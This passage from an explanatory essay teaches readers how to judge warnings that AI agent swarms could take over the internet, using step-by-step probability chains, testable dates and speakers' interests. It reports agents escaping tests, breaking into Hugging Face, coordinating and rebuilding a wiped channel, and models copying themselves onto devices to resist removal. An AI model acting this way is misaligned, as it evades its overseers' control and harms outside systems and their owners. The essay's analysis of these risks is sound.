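Here each p is the probability of a step, given that all the earlier ones have happened. In an invented example, the probabilities are 90 per cent for getting out, 50 for a harmful goal, 80 for coordination, 40 for computing power, 25 for outgrowing removal, 20 for surviving countermeasures and 10 for damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Their product is 0.00072, or about one in 1,400. Without the damage step it is 0.0072, so an AI botnet that survives is ten times as likely as one that survives and does that much damage.

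People often go wrong by estimating each step separately, as if the steps had nothing to do with one another. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that agents improve very quickly over the next year. If they do, each of the four hardest steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, and if they don't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Averaged over both possibilities, every step has a 24 per cent chance, and 0.24⁴ is about 0.3 per cent. But fast progress would help with all four steps at once, so the correct calculation is:

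0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.082

That is 8.2 per cent, about 25 times the first answer.

Success at one step can also make another step harder. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a trade-off between stealth and speed, because a worm that sends files of several gigabytes to each new device leaves visible traffic. A worm that spreads quickly might therefore be easier to remove, and estimating its chances of spreading and of avoiding removal separately would overstate the danger.

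Another mistake is to list too many steps, which can make anything look impossible without any new evidence. If a sceptic splits each of the seven steps into five and gives every part a generous 90 per cent chance, the probability of the whole chain is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it is about four in a million.

A good check is to try the same method on something that happened. Before July, a sceptic could have listed 20 things that had to go right for the agents to break into Hugging Face, including an impossible task, a package server that let agents name folders, and login credentials left in public. If each had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all 20 would be about one in 1,250. Unlikely things do happen, but the list also describes only one route. When OpenAI wiped the message board, the agents built another. Ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would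 give a 40 per cent chance that at least one works.

### Vague words and dates that nothing can test

A probability that AI agents will "take over" the internet means little unless the forecaster defines the term. It could mean controlling every network, which nobody has come close to doing, or running a large botnet that is hard to remove, which Kimwolf's operators did without AI agents. A usable definition might be control of 10 per cent of the world's connected devices for 30 days. That is very roughly two billion devices, or about 1,100 times XLab's estimate for Kimwolf.

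A count of compromised machines can depend on what "compromised" means. CyberMaterial's *AI Powered Worm Prototype Spreads* reports that the Toronto worm compromised 27 of 33 machines, but the worm gained elevated access to about 23 on average. The higher figure may come from one good run, or it may include machines on which the worm gained only limited access.

A date helps readers judge a warning only if something observable should happen by then; otherwise, it just makes the warning sound precise. Amodei worried that a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover within 6 to 12 months. If September 2027 passes without a takeover, he can still say that the capability existed but nobody used it. Anthropic's October forecast is better in this respect because researchers can test part of it.

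*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario on the forum LessWrong that departs from the better-known *AI 2027*, describes self-replicating AI systems spreading without human oversight from mid-2026. This is easy to check, and it has not visibly happened so far. According to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic had not seen a full rogue replicator by October. This counts against the scenario's timing, but much less against the idea of rogue replication.

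Other claims are almost impossible to disprove. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND told CBS News that AI will get its way and that "we don't know how, but we know it's going to". No step in that claim can be tested. In the subtitle of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra calls the attack a warning shot that might be the last. She may be right, but a long quiet period would not be evidence for it, just as a failed search is not evidence of hidden swarms on social media.

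Analogies need similar care. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on get the catch. They argue that well-behaved AI agents may likewise lose out to badly behaved ones if nothing punishes bad behaviour. This hypothesis is reasonable, and researchers could test it by measuring which agents win work in a shared market, but the analogy is not evidence for it. The Hugging Face message boards do support the essay's more modest claim that testing agents one at a time will not reveal how a group behaves.

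### How much a speaker's interest should count

A warning from somebody who gains by it is still some evidence. How much depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if it were false:

odds after hearing it = odds before × P(warns if true) / P(warns if false)

Suppose a reader thinks a threat has a 2 per cent chance of being real, and that a company would warn of it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. A warning from the company should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 3 per cent. If the company would warn only 6 per cent of the time when the threat was not real, the estimate should rise to about 23 per cent.

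A company's motive matters more when it merely asserts something than when it publishes an experiment, because readers can examine the experiment's method. Engadget notes that Anthropic filed to sell shares soon after its October post. The filing is a reason to ask what the company left out, but it does not change how many devices GLM-5.2 reached. Statements that hurt the speaker, such as Anthropic's admission that it had been too charitable in explaining its own incidents, deserve extra weight.

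Sceptics also have interests, as do researchers with no financial stake. Summerfield and colleagues observe that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers on scheming, and that sincerely worried people can over-interpret what they see.

### Mistakes that sceptics make

Sceptics' most common mistake is to refute the largest claim and dismiss the smaller ones with it. An AI system that can't control every router might still disable a hospital. Watkins, an expert quoted by Live Science, says that something as powerful as Mythos cannot currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. That seems right, but much smaller models have replicated themselves in experiments. Watkins avoids the mistake by also naming a smaller danger, criminals who use agents to speed up what they already do.

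Sceptics can also wrongly dismiss a threat because it is not new. Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that hijacked household devices are not a new risk, but that AI can attack them at "unprecedented speed and scale". This matters because speed can determine whether a botnet grows or dies out.

Sceptics, like people who give warnings, should say what would change their conclusion. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas does this fairly well. He told CBS News that the danger will not arrive until criminals have dedicated computing resources for long enough. Investigators could check this by looking at the computing resources hackers rent and steal.

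### One warning and one dismissal

Evidence supports the steps in Amodei's warning that concern agents' behaviour. Agents have escaped, attacked outsiders and coordinated, though all by accident and in one company's tests. His claim that they will become more capable extrapolates from rapid recent progress. The claims that a swarm could spread across the internet and resist removal were only assertions in September, as was the damage figure.

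The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes the October post as apparently the first attempt to explain how such a botnet might work. The post added a simplified experiment as evidence that the botnet could spread, but only an extrapolation as evidence that it could survive. Schneier's remark that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away gives the survival claim some support, although Deutsche Telekom repaired its customers' routers remotely in 2016.

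No new evidence has strengthened the $100 billion damage figure. Engadget reports that Sony put its lost revenue from the Mirai attack at about $2.7 million, and it would take about 37,000 losses of that size to reach $100 billion.

A testable version of the warning could be that by 12 September 2027, agents acting without human direction will have kept control of a million devices for 30 days despite efforts to remove them. That outcome would be far smaller than the loss of the entire internet, but still alarming.

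A low probability would not settle whether to slow AI development. With the invented numbers above, one chance in 1,400 of losing $300 billion is an expected loss of about $216 million. Whether a slowdown is worth its cost also depends on the smaller, likelier disasters, which that figure leaves out.

John Thickstun's dismissal is more specific than most. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, he calls the idea of models that keep reappearing on other systems "completely unrealistic", because today's smart models need massive data centres. This challenges the steps in the warning that involve computing power and spreading, but it does not address the evidence on how models behave, and he did not claim that it did.

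His premise is roughly right for thousands of copies of the best models. But before he spoke in September, Palisade's experiment and the Toronto worm had provided evidence that smaller models could copy themselves. He also didn't mention that agents on a few servers could control ordinary malware, which would be cheaper.

Thickstun made a weaker claim in the same interview, that an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely anytime soon. This claim is much better supported, because the experiments used easy targets and nobody was trying to remove the copies.
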